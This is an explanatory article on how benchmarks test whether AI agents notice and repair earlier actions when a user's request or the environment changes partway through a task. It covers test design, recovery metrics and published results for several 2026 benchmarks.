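# Testing whether AI agents can recover when a task changes midway: undoing earlier actions and keeping to deadlines

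## What a recovery test measures

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. Agents send messages, make bookings and edit files for their users, and the task can change after some of this work is done. For example, a friend might propose another time, or a payment call might time out. Some of the agent's earlier work then no longer fits what the user wants. In a recovery test, the tester lets an agent begin a task, disturbs the task partway, and checks whether the agent has corrected that earlier work.

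### The agent and its loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a request, the harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

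In the simplest design, the agent's only memory of what it has done is that growing prompt, which has a maximum length. The harness controls what goes into it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A harness that drops a notification can ruin a run as thoroughly as bad judgement by the model.

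An agent's final message is weak evidence that it succeeded. In Anthropic's example, the agent may say "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Environment state, read actions and write actions

That database is part of the environment state, which is everything stored in the systems the agent acts on. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, the state includes bookings and cancellations for a travel task, a ledger and its journal entries for a finance task, and the repository's files, test runs and submitted change requests for a software task. The agent sees only what its tools return, so its information about the state can be incomplete or out of date.

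A read action, such as searching an inbox, looks something up without changing the environment state. A write action, such as sending an email, changes the state. Only write actions leave anything to repair, but a recovering agent usually needs read actions to find out what to repair.

The distinction between tools that only read data and tools that change it is less dependable outside a simulation. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, the supplier of a tool can mark it as read-only, and software should treat an unmarked tool as one that may change or destroy data. The mark is a hint that nothing enforces, so a tool marked read-only can still delete files. Benchmark designers mostly avoid this problem because they write the tools themselves.

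### The running example: a flat viewing

A user wants to view a flat with a friend, Kaida. The user asks the agent to put the viewing of Flat A in the calendar for 14:00, to email Kaida the details and to book a cab for half an hour before. The user adds that if Kaida prefers another flat or another time, the agent should switch everything to her choice and confirm it with her. (The idea comes from a task that Froger, Andrews and colleagues published in *Gaia2* (2026).) The agent makes three write actions:

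1. It enters the viewing of Flat A in the calendar for 14:00.
2. It emails Kaida the address and the time.
3. It books a cab to Flat A for 13:30.

Kaida then replies that she would rather see Flat B, at 16:00. All three effects are now stale.

| Where | Stale effect | Correct final state |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Viewing of Flat A at 14:00 | One viewing, Flat B at 16:00 |
| Email | Kaida has a message naming Flat A at 14:00 | A further message to Kaida confirms Flat B at 16:00 |
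| Cab | Booking to Flat A for 13:30 | No cab at 13:30; one cab to Flat B at 15:30 |

### Why an undisturbed run cannot show recovery

Many benchmarks would stop before Kaida's reply. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *DynaWeave* that most existing test environments assume little changes after a task begins except through the agent's own actions. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) find in *When Users Change Their Mind* that benchmarks of long tasks generally don't let the user interrupt. Under these conditions, an action that was correct when the agent took it can't later become wrong. The agent would make its three write actions and pass, without being tested on whether it would notice the reply or remember that there was a cab to cancel.

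An agent that makes a mistake in a static test and then corrects it has shown a kind of recovery. But the tester does not control when this happens, and a careful agent makes few mistakes to recover from. *Recovery-Bench* avoids this problem by starting agents in environments that failed runs left behind and giving them the action histories of those runs.

Adding a disturbance to an old benchmark is tricky because the answer key becomes outdated along with the plan. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user moving a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00. The original check would reject the now-correct 16:00 booking, while deleting the check would accept a booking at any hour. The tester has to replace the expected time and keep every other requirement unchanged.

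Then there is the matter of what a failure means. An agent that fails an interrupted task may have mishandled the interruption, or it may never have been able to do the task at all. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate these by splitting the success rate under a fault into two terms:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{fault}) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{fault, able})\,P(\text{able}) + P(\text{success} \mid \text{fault, unable})\,P(\text{unable})$$

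Here "able" means that the agent completes the same task when nothing goes wrong. Only the factor $P(\text{success} \mid \text{fault, able})$ measures recovery. To estimate it, the tester runs each task twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, and keeps only the pairs in which the run without the fault succeeds. The conditional recovery rate is the share of these pairs in which the run with the fault also succeeds.

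The plain score and the conditional recovery rate can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent completes 60 of 100 tasks undisturbed and 30 of those 60 when interrupted, while a second completes 90 undisturbed and 36 of those 90 when interrupted. If neither agent completes any other interrupted task, the second has the better plain score (36% against 30%) but the worse conditional recovery rate (40% against 50%). Comparing the recovery rates still needs some care, because they cover different tasks, and the 60 that the first agent can do are probably the easier ones.

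### Four kinds of interruption

An interruption is anything that changes or breaks a task after the agent has begun it. Interruptions differ in what they disrupt, and an agent that can handle one kind may fail on another.

The user may change the request. Zou and colleagues distinguish additions, revisions and retractions. For the flat viewing, an addition might be "book a cab home as well", a revision "I meant Flat C", and a retraction "forget the cab". The environment is exactly as the agent left it, but the tester judges success against the final version of the request.

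The environment may change while the user's wishes stay the same. For example, another customer may take the hotel room that the agent had just found free. In an example from *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the user has asked for the cheapest flight, and ticket prices change while the agent is still working. Yang and colleagues distinguish these cases from changed requests by describing the situation at step $t$ as a triple $(S_t, g_t, z_t)$, where $S_t$ is the environment state together with outside information, $g_t$ is what the task currently requires, and $z_t$ records the clock and the events so far. An outside event changes $S_t$, while a user who revises the request changes $g_t$.

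The distinction is partly about authority. If a meeting room becomes unavailable, the agent should look for another room, because losing the room does not by itself permit the agent to move the meeting to another hour. Kaida's reply is also an outside event, since Kaida is not the user. The agent must change the plan in response only because the user said in advance to follow her choice.

A tool call may fail without showing whether it took effect. Sah and colleagues describe a subscription renewal in which the payment service takes the money but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives only a timeout. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. Repeating the call would charge the customer twice, but giving up would let the subscription lapse if the charge had not gone through. The uncertainty comes from the agent's own action, not from a changed request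 or outside interference with the environment. An error message that reliably rules out any change, such as a refusal because of an invalid date, leaves no such uncertainty.

Finally, a run may break off because the user stops it, the harness crashes or the conversation becomes too long for the model. The effects of the agent's actions stay in the environment, but the agent may lose its record of having caused them. A cab booked before a crash, for example, will still arrive at 13:30 even if the restarted agent doesn't know about it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the harness, the log and the working files in a single container, an isolated computing environment. When a container failed, the session was lost. The engineers later moved the log outside the container so that a new harness could read it and continue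 from the last recorded event. *ContinuityBench* tests recovery from such breaks under controlled conditions by resuming the half-finished task from the live environment state and varying how much information about the earlier work the agent receives.

Real tasks can mix these. Kaida's reply may arrive, and the call that cancels the cab may then time out.

### The parts of a recovery test

Hui and colleagues write a test case as $(\mathcal{E}, \Phi, u, q, \mathrm{CL})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is an environment with its possible states and its tools, $\Phi$ is a set of triggers that alter the environment, $u$ is a user profile, $q$ is the user's request, and $\mathrm{CL}$ is a checklist for success. Recovery tests in general are easier to compare using six parts, some of which this notation combines: the starting state, the interruption, the available repairs, the clock, the ground truth, and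 the scoring rule.

The starting state is everything in the environment before the agent's first action. For the flat viewing, it includes the calendar, the inbox, the property listings and the cab service. Testers give every agent the same starting state.

An interruption needs a trigger and an effect. The trigger may be a particular tool call by the agent, a particular time or a random draw. The effect must change what the agent needs to do, or the agent could pass by ignoring it. Hui and colleagues check this by running the original plan in the altered environment and confirming that it fails. Zou and colleagues apply the same idea to user messages, requiring that the correct answer be different without the message.

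The available repairs are the tools the agent can use to correct its earlier write actions. An agent undoes a write action by restoring exactly what it changed. If that isn't possible, the agent can compensate by repairing the effect another way, for example by cancelling a booking for a fee. The designer's choice of repairs determines much of a test's difficulty, since an agent whose cab app has no cancel function can do little except tell the user. Hui and colleagues deliberately include tasks with no valid way to finish, in which the agent should recognise this and report it.

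Designers disagree most about how time should pass in the test. *AGIBenchmark* has no real-time events and issues corrections only after the agent does something, such as reading a document for the first time. Yang and colleagues use a virtual clock that advances by a set duration with each tool call, so long deliberation between calls uses no simulated time. Froger and colleagues advance the simulated clock by the time the model takes to generate its answer, so an event can arrive while the model is still composing a reply to the previous one.

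Before the run, annotators or software specify the ground truth, which is either the correct final state or the correct set of write actions. A program called the verifier, sometimes with a language model as judge, then compares the agent's run with the ground truth. Hui and colleagues apply a checklist to the final state of each solvable task. Froger and colleagues compare the agent's write actions with the smallest sequence that solves the task.

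The scoring rule turns that comparison into a number. It can be strict, requiring every check to pass, or lenient, giving credit for the share that do. Since a model's output varies from run to run, testers usually try each task several times. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the test's criteria. Pass@1 is the probability that the agent completes a task on a single attempt, which testers often estimate by averaging over repeated independent runs. Anthropic also describes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits coding, where a failed draft does little harm, but it suits bookings and emails poorly because outside a test every failed attempt would leave its own effects behind.

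## When the user changes the request

A changed request is the easiest interruption to stage, because the tester only has to send the agent another message. How much the agent has to repair depends on what it had already done when the message arrived, and tests of changed requests often don't control this.

### How InterruptBench stages a change of mind

Zou and colleagues built their benchmark, InterruptBench, from WebArena-Lite, a human-checked collection of 165 web tasks. The agent clicks, types and navigates on five kinds of self-hosted website (a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's administration pages), using up to 30 model calls per task.

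Each of these tasks already has a complete request and a known answer. Claude Opus 4.5 split every request into a flawed opening request and a later message that corrects it. In an addition, the opening request lacks a detail. In a revision, it contains a wrong detail, and in a retraction, it contains a condition that the user later drops. For example, if the complete request is to enter a viewing of Flat C in the calendar for 14:00 and email Kaida about it, an addition might open without the time, a revision with Flat A instead of Flat C, and a retraction with an extra request for a cab.

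The messages had to meet three constraints:

1. The opening request and the message together mean the same as the original request, so the original answer key still applies.
2. The message is necessary for reaching the correct answer.
3. The message sounds like something a real user would write.

The researchers also reviewed every message by hand.

To time the interruption, the harness first runs the agent on the opening request to the end and records its actions. It then replays these actions from the start, stops at 60% of the run's length and inserts the message that changes the request. If the first run took 20 actions, the message comes after the twelfth. The agent then continues on its own. The message always arrives between two actions, so the test does not cover interrupting a model while it is reasoning.

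### Success after the message

Zou and colleagues judge a run by the agent's answer, the page it ends on or a program that inspects the result. To see how quickly an agent adapts, they plot the share of runs that succeed within $k$ actions of the interruption:

$$SR(k) = \frac{\#\{\, i : \tau_i \le k \,\}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions between the interruption and success in run $i$. The sign # means the number of runs that meet the condition in braces, so a run that never succeeds is not counted for any $k$.

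For all six models tested, the success rate rises steeply over about the first ten actions after the user's message and then flattens, so an agent that hasn't succeeded by then seldom succeeds later. When the user adds to the request, Claude Opus 4.5 reaches about 50% within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reaches 33% and 38%.

The researchers also pair each interrupted run with a run of the same task in which the message never comes. Either run can succeed or fail, which gives four possible outcomes per pair. These are the counts for Claude Opus 4.5:

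| Type of message | Succeeds only with the message | Succeeds with and without it | Succeeds only without it | Fails both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 70 | 21 | 1 | 73 |
| Revision | 86 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Retraction | 41 | 44 | 6 | 74 |

With an addition, Opus 4.5 succeeds in 70 + 21 = 91 of 165 runs (55%), against 21 + 1 = 22 (13%) when the message never arrives. The same sums give 89 against 4 for revisions and 85 against 50 for retractions. (The captions of the paper's revision and retraction tables swap two of the outcomes. The counts here follow the definitions in its main text, which agree with its curves.)

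Fifty runs succeed without the retraction message, which is a problem for the benchmark. If every retraction were necessary, as the second constraint requires, an agent that never receives it should almost always fail. Apparently an agent can often reach the right answer while still obeying the condition the user meant to drop. Revisions better test whether an agent uses what it is told, since only 4 of the 165 runs succeed without them.

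Agents take few extra actions when a message from the user adds to the request. The average change ranges from one action fewer for Opus 4.5 to 0.8 more for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Output tokens rise for every model, by 138 per run for Opus 4.5 (8%) and by 1,699 for Haiku 4.5 (44%). The 99 tasks that Haiku fails with or without the message account for 93% of its extra tokens. In the 52 tasks that it completes only with the message, Haiku takes 2.3 fewer actions and uses 331 more tokens. The paper's text gives much higher figures for these 52 tasks, but its table shows that those figures belong to the three tasks that Haiku completes only without the message.

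In a further experiment, the opening request had several flaws at once, and the user sent up to three messages of mixed types. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 5% of runs with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped improving after the second message, at about 21%. Each message carries information that the agent needs, so the rise is not evidence that interruptions help. The comparison with a single addition seems more informative. Opus 4.5 ends up with the complete request in both cases, but it succeeds in 42% of runs after three messages and 55% after a single addition. Some of that gap probably comes from having to reconcile three changes, though the worse opening requests may also have misled the agent more.

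### Why a high score is weak evidence of undoing

The messages in InterruptBench are designed to supply information and "do not invalidate progress already made", so an agent can often succeed by carrying on from where it is. The scores also combine runs in which the agent had already changed something with runs in which it had only looked around.

Zou and colleagues describe one case in which an earlier action can cause an error. The user asks for a comparison of walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the directions page of the map site, enters a starting point in downtown Pittsburgh and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, another place in the city. In the failing run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the "From" field and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run,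 it replaces the starting point, has the site recompute the routes and reports the new difference.

This repairs stale state, but the repair is very easy because nobody else has seen the old route and overwriting one field removes it. If the user of the flat-viewing agent wrote "I meant Flat C" after all three write actions, Kaida would already have the wrong address and the cab would be due at the wrong flat.

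In larger samples too, agents that notice a message do not always act on it fully. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 181 web tasks in which the user adds or replaces conditions during the run. The models reacted sensibly within three actions to roughly two thirds of the messages. Claude Opus 5.5's final results met 68% of the conditions in the messages it had reacted to in this way, and 63% of the conditions in the other messages.

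When the message comes at a fixed share of the run, the amount of repair also depends on how early the agent tends to make its write actions. Suppose two agents each need ten tool calls for the flat viewing. The first does all its reading first and makes its three write actions in calls 8 to 10. The second adds the viewing to the calendar in call 2, emails Kaida in call 4 and books the cab in call 6. If "I meant Flat C" arrives at 60%, after call 6, the first agent has nothing to undo, while the second has to edit the calendar entry, send Kaida a correction and rebook the cab.

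Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured how large such differences are. They sent each message when the agent reached a milestone that any successful run must pass, such as seeing the first search results. A language model judged when the agent had reached it. On average, the first milestone fell at 57% of the length of an uninterrupted run, close to InterruptBench's 60%. But for nearly half of the tasks, its position varied by more than 40 percentage points between agents. A message sent at a fixed percentage can therefore reach different agents at quite different stages of the same task.

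Zou and colleagues also interrupted the run at other points, from 20% to 80% of the way through, and concluded that large models cope better with later interruptions, while smaller models cope worse. The evidence for this is weak. Opus 4.5 improves from 47% with the earliest message to 57% with the latest, but Sonnet 4.5 drops from 47% to 42%, and several rows for other models duplicate each other.

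The baseline is also a problem because the uninterrupted agent never learns what the user finally wants. The gap between 91 and 22 successes therefore mostly reflects how much the information in the message helps. To measure how much interruption hurts performance, a tester has to compare the interrupted agent with one that has the complete request from the start. The original WebArena-Lite requests would have worked for this comparison.

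### The same information, early or late

*AGIBenchmark* makes that comparison using 24 synthetic tasks in eight groups, ranging from travel booking and invoice matching to code repair. It tests fifteen small open-weight models on every task through the same harness. In the condition called C0, the agent has the final information from the start. In C1, one piece of information, such as an expense limit, is outdated at the start, and the agent receives a correction with the result of the first tool call that uses that information. The correction states what has changed and where to read the current version. The designers checked for every task that a solution based on the outdated information fails, so an agent cannot pass C1 by ignoring the correction. A further condition, C2, concerns ambiguous replies from tools.

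Fifteen models and 24 tasks make 360 pairs of runs:

| | Success in C1 | Failure in C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in C0 | 77 | 52 |
| Failure in C0 | 20 | 211 |

Successes fell from 129 to 97. Of the 129 pairs that succeed in C0, 77 also succeed in C1, which gives a conditional recovery rate of 60%. That figure probably makes the agents look worse at handling corrections than they are, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. Let $p$ be the probability that a model completes a certain task, and suppose that the correction makes no difference at all. If the two runs are independent, then

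$$P(\text{success in C0, failure in C1}) = p(1-p) = P(\text{failure in C0, success in C1})$$

With $p = 0.5$, half of the pairs that succeed in C0 would fail in C1 by chance. On average, chance produces as many improvements as deteriorations, so the 20 improvements are a rough estimate of how many of the 52 deteriorations are noise. The net loss of 32 successes, or 9 percentage points, is a better estimate of how much the correction reduced success. It is still uncertain, because the models share the same 24 tasks and three of those tasks account for 19 of the 52 deteriorations.

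Repeated runs of the same task can differ. All the models sample their output with some randomness, and C0 and C1 use different random seeds. A handover between machines also caused eleven runs to be repeated with the same seed. The three pairs that stayed on the same machine matched token for token. The eight pairs that ran with different graphics drivers all diverged, and in five of them either the score or the delivery of the correction differed. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports large variation between attempts on desktop tasks in which a simulated user interrupts or gives follow-up instructions. On a subset of these tasks, Kimi K2.6 had a single-attempt success rate of 27%, but it completed 39% of them at least once in six attempts.

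As in InterruptBench, the agents in *AGIBenchmark* usually had little to undo, because most corrections arrive before the agent has committed to anything. In the three software tasks, however, the correction comes after the agent's first successful edit of a source file, so the agent has to revise work it has begun. On these tasks, seven pairs improved and one got worse. These are too few pairs to show that revising one's own work is easy, but they give no sign that such revision caused the overall loss.

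### Results on newer models

InterruptBench tested models of the Claude 4.5 generation and its contemporaries, which are well behind the current frontier. Later experiments with newer models suggest that how much difficulty a changed request causes depends heavily on whether the change adds to the original request or replaces it.

When later messages only add requirements, receiving them late can even help. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 61 tasks that involved extending existing software. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they had all the requirements at the start and 51.6% when the requirements came in stages. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, completed 59.0% and 68.9%, respectively. Part of the advantage may have little to do with handling changes. An agent that works in stages gets a new round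 of work at each stage, and it can infer something about its progress because the new requests leave out whatever already works.

Giving models conditions late had no consistent effect on the web tasks of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. They took 30 tasks in which the later messages only add conditions, and gave five models the same conditions either at the start or during the run. Of the 150 pairs of model and task, 48 scored better when the conditions came during the run, 42 scored worse and 60 stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with late conditions on 14 tasks and better on 5, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol did better on 15 and worse on 9. With only 30 tasks per model, some of this difference could be chance.

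The evidence on replaced information conflicts. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) constructs conversations backwards from existing tasks. Earlier turns contain details that the user later replaces, and by the final turn the user wants exactly what the original task specifies. Two such revisions barely affected GPT-5.5. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99% to 97%, and on 50 real software problems it rose from 86% to 90%, a difference of two problems. The software result is more relevant to recovery because each revision arrived after the agent had submitted a solution to the previous version, so the agent had its own code to change. Switching to a different but related task lowered GPT-5.5's mathematics accuracy further, to 87.5%.

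Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found far larger losses. In their dialogues, the user later replaces some values and withdraws some conditions. They included a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of 125 tasks when given the final request directly, but 18% when it had to work the request out from the hardest dialogues. The length of the dialogues explains little of the loss, since the mean score fell from 0.778 to 0.734 in a control with equally many turns but no changes, compared with 0.469 when the request changed.

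One likely reason for the disagreement is that the amount of outdated information differed between the studies. Tack and colleagues used two revisions in these runs, while the hardest dialogues of Zhang, Cao and colleagues had about 37 turns and included both replacements and withdrawals. In most of Zhang, Cao and colleagues' tasks, the agent only gives an answer at the end, so it has no earlier write actions to undo. It fails because it misjudges which parts of the conversation still hold. Giving one model the exact final request just before it answered raised its mean score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 it reached without the dialogue. Outdated statements can evidently worsen an agent's performance even when its context also includes the current request.

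A harness can reduce this problem by merging all the instructions so far into one up-to-date request whenever the user changes something. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the average share of conditions that the agent satisfied rose from 0.647 to 0.718, and the average run shrank from 50 steps to 45. Starting again with a fresh browser lowered the share to 0.586, because the agent had to repeat its work. Restarting would be even worse for an agent that had already booked a cab, since the booking would remain.

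Another condition in Feng and colleagues' study shows more directly how well agents repair finished work. In this condition, the agent also receives reports of what is broken. These reports raised the overall completion rate to 64.1%, but when a stage failed its checks, the agents made it fully correct within two rounds of correction in only 15.4% of cases. They also broke earlier work, and 11.4% of the requirements that had once passed failed a later check. The user in these tasks never withdraws a requirement, so the agents were fixing their own mistakes and never had to remove work the user no longer wanted.

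Real users sometimes reject finished work. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use, the user reverts work the agent has already committed and asks for a completely different approach.

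## Changes in the environment after the agent has acted

When users change a request, they tell the agent. The agent may learn of other changes through a notification, or not at all. Testing how an agent copes with these other changes requires an environment in which other people and companies also act. Gaia2, which Froger and colleagues at Meta published in February 2026, runs on such an environment.

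### A simulated phone with other people in it

Gaia2 runs on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE), whose two basic parts are apps and events. An app, such as Emails or Cabs, stores its own data and provides tools for reading and changing it. Gaia2 uses a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools. The phone comes in ten versions, each with the messages, contacts and appointments of a different invented user. Each version holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of content, not counting files, so an agent usually has to search for what it needs.

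In ARE, an event is anything that happens on the phone, whether the agent, the user or the simulation causes it, and every event is logged with its time. A tester can schedule an event for a fixed time or for a set delay after another event. A conditional event happens once a set condition is met, so the tester can have the cab company cancel a ride if and only if the agent has booked one.

The events of a scenario form a dependency graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the second waits for the first, and an event with several incoming arrows waits for all of them. The arrows never form a loop, so no two events can wait for each other. The tester can use the graph to make sure that Kaida never answers an email the agent hasn't sent.

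Whether the agent hears of an event depends on the notification level. Before each call to the model, the harness adds any new notifications to the agent's context. ARE has three preset levels:

| Level | Events that produce a notification | In the flat viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The user's messages | The agent finds Kaida's reply only if it checks the inbox |
| Medium | Also incoming emails and chat messages, calendar entries that attendees add or delete, order updates, and cancelled or finished rides | The agent hears of Kaida's reply, and of a cancelled cab |
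| High | Everything, including new products and new flats | The agent also hears when the app lists another flat |

Gaia2 uses the medium level by default. An agent with nothing left to do can call a tool that waits for the next notification. The simulation then jumps from event to event, so a wait of several hours takes very little real time.

### From the first plan to the repair

People wrote and annotated 800 scenarios for Gaia2, 160 for each of five abilities. The ability that matters most here is Adaptability, and its scenarios all have the same four steps. For the flat viewing they would be:

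1. The user gives the task, including what to do if Kaida prefers another flat or time.
2. The agent makes its three write actions and reports to the user.
3. Kaida's reply arrives, asking for Flat B at 16:00.
4. The agent repairs all three stale effects.

The event in step 3, such as a reply to an email or the cancellation of a ride, is always a consequence of something the agent did. Annotators also add distractor events, which resemble the relevant event and can lead the agent to make a wrong change. In the flat viewing example, a distractor could be an email from another friend who wants to move a different appointment to 16:00.

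One change can lead to another. In a scenario that Froger and colleagues presented at a conference in April 2026, the user wants a call with Kaitlyn at 9:00 the next day and a call with Adelaide at 8:00 on Friday. The agent must email the details, update the calendar if either person reschedules, cancel and notify the attendees if there is a conflict, and ask for a new time if either person cancels. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to 9:00 on Friday. The agent has to delete the outdated calendar entries, write to Adelaide, and resolve a conflict on Friday that wasn't in the original plan.

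### The scores of 2025

The table shows the percentage of scenarios that selected models passed, averaged over three runs. Execution scenarios require a series of write actions, with no unexpected changes later. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.1 come from Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, whose scores for the other models match the paper's.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 31.2 |
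| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 20.4 |

The Noise scenarios take 160 tasks from all five abilities and add random tool failures, changes to how the agent must call the tools, and irrelevant events such as spam. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those in the Adaptability column. Froger and colleagues provide a better comparison by varying the amount of noise on the same tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 31.2% of them with no noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. The rise at the low level is probably chance, so other differences of a few points may be too. The experiment does not separate the effect of failing tools from that of irrelevant events.

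These numbers are out of date. In June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's leaderboard was dated 30 September 2025, and 42.1% was still the highest Adaptability score. Every model on it is now several generations old, but Gaia2 is still in use. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) includes 128 of its scenarios, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) provides a version of all 800 that standard agents can run. The annotated solutions passed in all 800 cases, so no agent fails because a scenario is impossible to pass.

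### What the Adaptability score combines

A turn in Gaia2 starts with a message from the user or a notification, and it ends when the agent reports to the user. In the Adaptability scenarios, the event comes after the report, between two turns. The agent is therefore reopening a task it has just finished, although *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* describes this ability as "adjusting ongoing task execution". Kaida's reply can't arrive after the agent has emailed her but before it has booked the cab. (With two events, the second could arrive while the agent is still dealing with the first.) The change is also easy to notice, because the notification of the new email starts the agent's next turn.

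The second turn only starts if the verifier has accepted the agent's write actions in the first. The probability of passing is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{first turn correct}) \times P(\text{repair correct} \mid \text{first turn correct})$$

Only the second factor concerns adaptation, and the published score does not separate it from the first. If first turns were as hard as Execution scenarios, dividing the Adaptability score by the Execution score would give a repair rate of 68% for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, 58% for GPT-5 (high) and 78% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Real first turns may well be easier or harder, so these rates are only a rough illustration. But they show that the model with the best Adaptability score need not be the best at adapting. The verifier already judges the first turn separately, so a tester could publish something close to a conditional recovery rate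 without new runs.

Gating the turns means that every agent begins the repair from nearly the same environment state, which is an advantage. But it also leaves out a hard and realistic case, in which Kaida replies to an agent that has sent her the wrong address. The harness has no annotated actions for Gaia2's test set, so there the next turn starts regardless of what the agent did in the first. An agent that got the first turn wrong continues, but it still fails the scenario.

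The prompt also makes the task easier. The annotation guidelines require the task to state what the agent may do if an event occurs, without giving the exact steps. Without this rule, an agent that asked the user before moving the viewing might be behaving well, and there would be no single correct set of write actions to annotate. But an agent that has read "if she replies to suggest another property or time" knows what to look for, so we can't tell from the score whether it would have noticed on its own that an unexpected email affects the plan.

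### Announced and silent changes

In ordinary work, changes often come in the middle of a task and without instructions. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has a simulated user edit the code that an agent is repairing. In the SWE-chat data, which comes from real users, 59% of coding sessions contain changes to the repository that the researchers attribute to the user.

The experiment uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a repair works. For nearly every task, a separate agent wrote a small edit, seven lines on average, that looks plausible but conflicts with the repair. The edit had to fail the tests both by itself and when combined with the correct repair. The harness inserts the edit, along with a message from the user, when the agent being tested reads or changes the relevant code. It can repeat this up to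 three times in a run.

When the environment was edited, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. GPT-5.5 fell from 80.5% to 79.2%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. Models with similar scores without the edits could score very differently with them, and MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth.

Being disturbed is not the difficulty. In a control with edits that did not conflict with the repair, seven of the models lost 0.1 points on average, compared with 7.2 points when the edits did conflict. For four models, Tan and colleagues also separated the message from the edit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

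| Model | Undisturbed | Message only | Silent edit | Edit with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 69.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 67.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |

Announcing the edit helped GLM 5.1, but the other three did slightly worse with the announcement than without it. With 200 tasks, differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign that an announcement solves the problem. It should help if agents fail mainly because they overlook the edit, but the agent in this test is already looking at the changed code, which probably makes the edit hard to miss.

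Agents do much worse when they have to check for changes themselves. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents geographic tasks, such as finding a restaurant that three people in different parts of a city can reach in time for dinner. Events follow a fixed schedule on a virtual clock, and the agent decides when to move the clock forward. For example, the chosen restaurant may become unavailable while another extends its opening hours. Each task has a static and a changing version with the same request and starting state, so the agent can't tell from the request that the answer may change.

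On 149 such pairs of tasks, nine models succeeded on average in 19.1% of the static versions, 5.7% of the versions where events affecting the task occurred, and 4.0% when unrelated events also occurred in the same city. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell by about half, from 26.2% to 14.1% and 13.4%, while Claude Sonnet 5's similar static score of 22.8% fell to 2.7% and 2.0%.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to measure noticing and replanning separately. In a further condition, three of the models received all the relevant updates directly and only had to work out a new answer. Their average success was:

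- 21.9% when nothing changed
- 16.3% when they received the updates
- 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves
- 5.4% when there were unrelated events too

On average, having to find the updates lowers the success rate more (by 9.1 points) than having to replan when given them (5.6 points). But 5.6 points is a poor estimate of how much replanning lowers success on tasks that the agent could otherwise do. Even when given the updates, a model failed at least two thirds of the tasks it had solved in the static version. Successes carried over from that version can therefore make up at most a third of its 21.9% success rate, or about 7 points of the 16.3% achieved with the updates. The rest must come from tasks that the model had failed when nothing changed. The events alter which answer is correct, and the new answer may sometimes be easier to find.

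Agents miss so much because they make most of their queries early and rarely check again after a change. In the logs, 72% to 95% of queries, depending on the model, fell in the first third of the available virtual time. When a relevant change occurred, the agent later queried what it had affected in only about a fifth of runs. Making more queries in total didn't reliably help, because an agent that checks the restaurant's opening hours five times before the closure and never after it still recommends a closed restaurant.

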